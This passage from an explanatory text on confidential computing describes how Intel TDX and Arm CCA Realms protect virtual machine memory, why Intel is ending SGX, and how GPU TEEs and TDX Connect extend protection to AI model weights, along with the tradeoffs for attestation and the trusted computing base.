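TENNOR, MammothDP and several of the language-model tests ran on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), not on SGX. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including its kernel, libraries and programs, from the server that hosts it. Arm's equivalent is the Realm, part of the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) that Arm introduced in 2021. Virtual machines protected by TDX, CCA or AMD's SEV are called confidential virtual machines.

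The hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, gives it memory and decides when it runs, but it can't read or change the contents. According to Dark Reading, the TDX boundary includes the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine) and its applications, but excludes the cloud provider and other customers.

### A memory access under TDX

A virtual machine uses two sets of page tables. The guest kernel's tables translate a program's virtual address into what the guest treats as a physical address. The hypervisor's tables then translate that address into a real location in memory, which normally lets the hypervisor access everything in the guest.

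For private memory, TDX moves control of these tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The module runs in its own processor mode, and the hypervisor must call it to add memory to a protected virtual machine or to run one. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), of IBM Research, list three older Intel technologies as the building blocks of TDX: virtualization hardware, memory encryption with multiple keys, and SGX.

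Suppose the bank runs its fraud model in such a virtual machine. When the program reads a weight:

1. The processor uses the guest kernel's page table to translate the program's address into a guest address.
2. One bit of the guest address marks it as private or shared. The weight is private, so the processor continues with the TDX module's tables. For a shared address it would use the hypervisor's.
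3. The processor attaches the number of this virtual machine's encryption key to the final address.
4. If the weight is not already in a cache, the memory controller fetches it and decrypts it with that key.

A hostile hypervisor can map a virtual machine's physical memory in its own page table, but the processor blocks it from using the virtual machine's key number. If it reads the memory with its own key number, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext, as on server SGX. The TDX module also records the owner of each page, much as SGX's page map does, so the hypervisor can't give one page to two virtual machines.

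Network and disk data must still pass through shared memory, so the guest kernel must share the right memory and treat whatever arrives there as untrusted. Intel (2024) says that applications can run unmodified but the guest operating system needs changes. TDX uses the same kind of memory encryption as server SGX, so interposer attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop work on it too.

### A memory access in a Realm

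CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The Realm world runs confidential virtual machines. The Root world contains the secure monitor, which used to share the secure world with the trusted OS. Huang and colleagues list which memory each world can access:

| Software in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
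| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a program in a Realm reads a weight:

1. The processor uses the guest kernel's page table to translate the program's address into a guest address.
2. It translates the guest address into a physical one with tables that the Realm Management Monitor maintains. This small hypervisor in the Realm world keeps Realms apart from one another.
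3. It looks up the physical address in the granule protection table, which records the world that each block of memory belongs to. If the current world may not access that block, the processor raises a fault.
4. If the weight has to come from main memory, an encryption engine decrypts it.

The ordinary hypervisor runs in the normal world. It can map a Realm's page into its own tables, but the access fails at the third step, which checks the granule protection table. Only the monitor in the Root world can change that table. Devices that read memory directly go through the same check.

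The basic design encrypts the whole Realm world with one key. An extension lets each Realm have its own.

Memory can also change worlds while the machine is running, in blocks as small as 4 kilobytes. When the firmware gives a page to a Realm, it has to remove any old translation from the processor's cache of translations, or the normal world can still reach the page. Software also has to erase the page before the page changes worlds, because the encryption engine doesn't guarantee erasure.

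### Why Realms do not replace TrustZone

Realms solve a problem that outside developers have with TrustZone. The developer of the face-recognition model, for example, could not load it into a phone's secure world without the phone maker's signature. A Realm runs outside the maker's trusted OS and can host an ordinary operating system. It also supports remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a report that combines evidence about the Realm with evidence about the platform's firmware.

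The secure world still handles devices such as a phone's fingerprint sensor, whose software must receive the sensor's signals directly. TrustZone makes this possible because the normal world can't interfere with secure interrupts. In a Realm, the ordinary hypervisor supplies the interrupts, and a hostile hypervisor can send them at times the guest's programmers didn't expect. Huang and colleagues consider this a weakness of CCA compared with TrustZone.

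CCA also fixes some weaknesses in TrustZone. A compromised trusted OS can no longer disable the barrier between worlds or tamper with the monitor, and it can't read a Realm's memory. The encryption engine also encrypts secure memory. CCA's finer division of memory would help a trusted application that suddenly needs room for a large model.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues knew of no commercial device with CCA enabled, so they estimated its speed by adapting Arm's CCA software to an older development board. Pure computation took about as long as under TrustZone, and memory-intensive work was slightly slower because of the extra translation. Reading and writing files was much faster than under TrustZone, where OP-TEE relies on a program in the normal world to do it. These results exclude the time needed for encryption and the granule check, because the board lacked the hardware for both. In November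 2025, Microsoft announced the Cobalt 200, a server processor with CCA for its own cloud.

### Why Intel is ending SGX

Intel announced the end of SGX on October 9, 2026, and will concentrate on TDX instead. Tom's Hardware noted that the announcement came only five years after Intel brought SGX to its mainstream servers. Diamond Rapids, the last Xeon generation with SGX, is due in 2027. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, described a working Diamond Rapids server at a partner's booth at a supercomputing conference in November.

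The main reason to isolate a whole virtual machine is the work SGX requires of developers. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), explains that adapting programs to enclaves is reasonable for small critical components but complicates development and maintenance across thousands of virtual servers. A bank can move its existing fraud-detection program into a TDX virtual machine without dividing it or replacing its libraries. Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already offer TDX virtual machines.

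LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets Intel's decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. AMD's SEV protected whole virtual machines from the start.

Moving the kernel inside the boundary also has a security benefit, because the program no longer has to treat every system call's result as a possible attack. The host can still send malicious data through virtual disks and network cards, but the guest's drivers must handle that data, and one team can harden those drivers for every application.

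The case for isolating a whole virtual machine is stronger for large AI models, because TDX handles a model that spans two processors better than SGX does. A virtual machine can also run a GPU's full driver, which an enclave can't.

### Extending the boundary to a GPU

TDX doesn't protect a GPU's own memory, so the GPU needs a TEE too. Nvidia introduced one with its H100 chips. In protected mode, the H100 stops the host from reading GPU memory and can sign a report about its own identity and firmware.

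The GPU still can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in shared memory. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way. A model that stays on the GPU only has to be transferred once, but a program that constantly moves data back and forth incurs the encryption overhead each time.

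Intel's TDX Connect removes the detour. The virtual machine first checks a device and accepts it into its boundary. The device can then read and write private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. According to Intel, TDX protects data on the main processor, the GPU's TEE protects it on the accelerator, and TDX Connect protects it as it moves between them.

Both the processor and the attached device have to support this. Intel's Xeon 6 does, and Nvidia said it planned to add support to its Blackwell GPUs, although SecurityWeek noted that neither Nvidia nor Microsoft gave a date. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* announced what it called the industry's first demonstration of the underlying device protocol with Azure Boost, at up to 400 gigabits per second. Azure Boost is Microsoft's own networking and storage hardware, so the demonstration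 does not show how the link performs with a GPU.

Before the bank releases the key to its weights, it needs evidence about the whole path:

| Evidence | What an administrator could do without it |
|---|---|
| The processor and TDX module are genuine and up to date | Imitate TDX in software, or exploit a known flaw |
| The virtual machine started with the expected software | Run a program that copies the weights |
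| The GPU is genuine, has current firmware and is in protected mode | Read the weights from the GPU's memory |
| This GPU is the one connected to this virtual machine | Show a good GPU's report and attach a different one |

The last item resembles the problem with attested TLS, where a valid quote could arrive over the wrong connection. The driver can solve it by agreeing on encryption keys with the GPU in the same exchange where the GPU proves its identity, so that only that GPU can decrypt the weights.

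The bank can check the GPU's report itself or have the software in the virtual machine check it. The second option is safe if the virtual machine's measurement includes the checking code. Either way, the bank has to trust Nvidia as well as Intel, and both companies' protections have to work. Someone with a stolen Intel signing key, such as those extracted in TEE.fail, could forge the virtual machine's quote and receive the weights without attacking a GPU. A model that runs on eight GPUs also needs evidence about all eight and protection for the links between them.

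### What an SGX user loses

Intel says SGX provides "the smallest trust boundary for confidential computing". If the bank moves its fraud model from a small enclave to a virtual machine, a Linux kernel, its drivers and every privileged service become part of the TCB. A flaw in the guest's network software could then expose the weights, even if TDX worked correctly.

In a TDX virtual machine, a bank employee with full privileges on the guest can also read the fraud program's memory. An enclave prevents this because it excludes anyone who controls the kernel, including the bank's own employees. If two companies put their programs in the same virtual machine, they depend on its kernel to keep the programs apart, as the bank and the film studio did in TrustZone. To avoid this, each company needs its own virtual machine.

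The TDX module is also part of the TCB, and a bug in it could affect every protected virtual machine on the server. The module is complex, and the base specification from Intel (2026) has 221 pages. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes a five-month search for vulnerabilities in the module that Intel and Google carried out in 2025. One focus was live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server.

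Attestation becomes less precise. With SGX, the bank can compare one number, MRENCLAVE, with the value from its own build. TDX measures the virtual machine's initial contents, which may be little more than the firmware that starts it. The software that loads later goes into running measurements, which the guest updates as follows:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

If the guest loads its kernel and then its settings, the final value depends on both and on their order. To interpret it, the bank needs a log of what was loaded and the expected hash of each item. A routine kernel update changes this value even if the fraud program stays the same. The cloud provider may also supply the starting firmware, and the bank can't judge the firmware's hash without knowing what the firmware does.

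A developer can recover some of this by shrinking the guest. Huang and colleagues suggest unikernels, which combine one program with only the operating system functions it needs. The bank could build a virtual machine that runs the fraud model, accepts encrypted payments and allows no logins. That would shut out its administrators and leave fewer components to measure, but would also bring back some of the work that TDX was supposed to save.

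The loss is greatest for services that deliberately put a small, sensitive program in an enclave. Intel's *Software Guard Extensions* reports that Microsoft used SGX enclaves to process card payments and had moved $25 billion in annual transactions to this system by November 2023. Key custody services such as Fireblocks are in the same position. Intel's migration guide covers TDX and confidential containers, but Antipov warns that organizations using SGX to verify specific components will have to redesign their protection. For a large fraud program or a language model, TDX is probably the better choice anyway, because few developers could have kept such a program's enclave small.

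TDX also relies on SGX for attestation. An SGX quoting enclave signs the quotes for TDX virtual machines, so Intel needs another way to sign them on processors after Diamond Rapids. According to Antipov, Intel is improving attestation and adding post-quantum cryptography to TDX. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signatures that quotes currently use.
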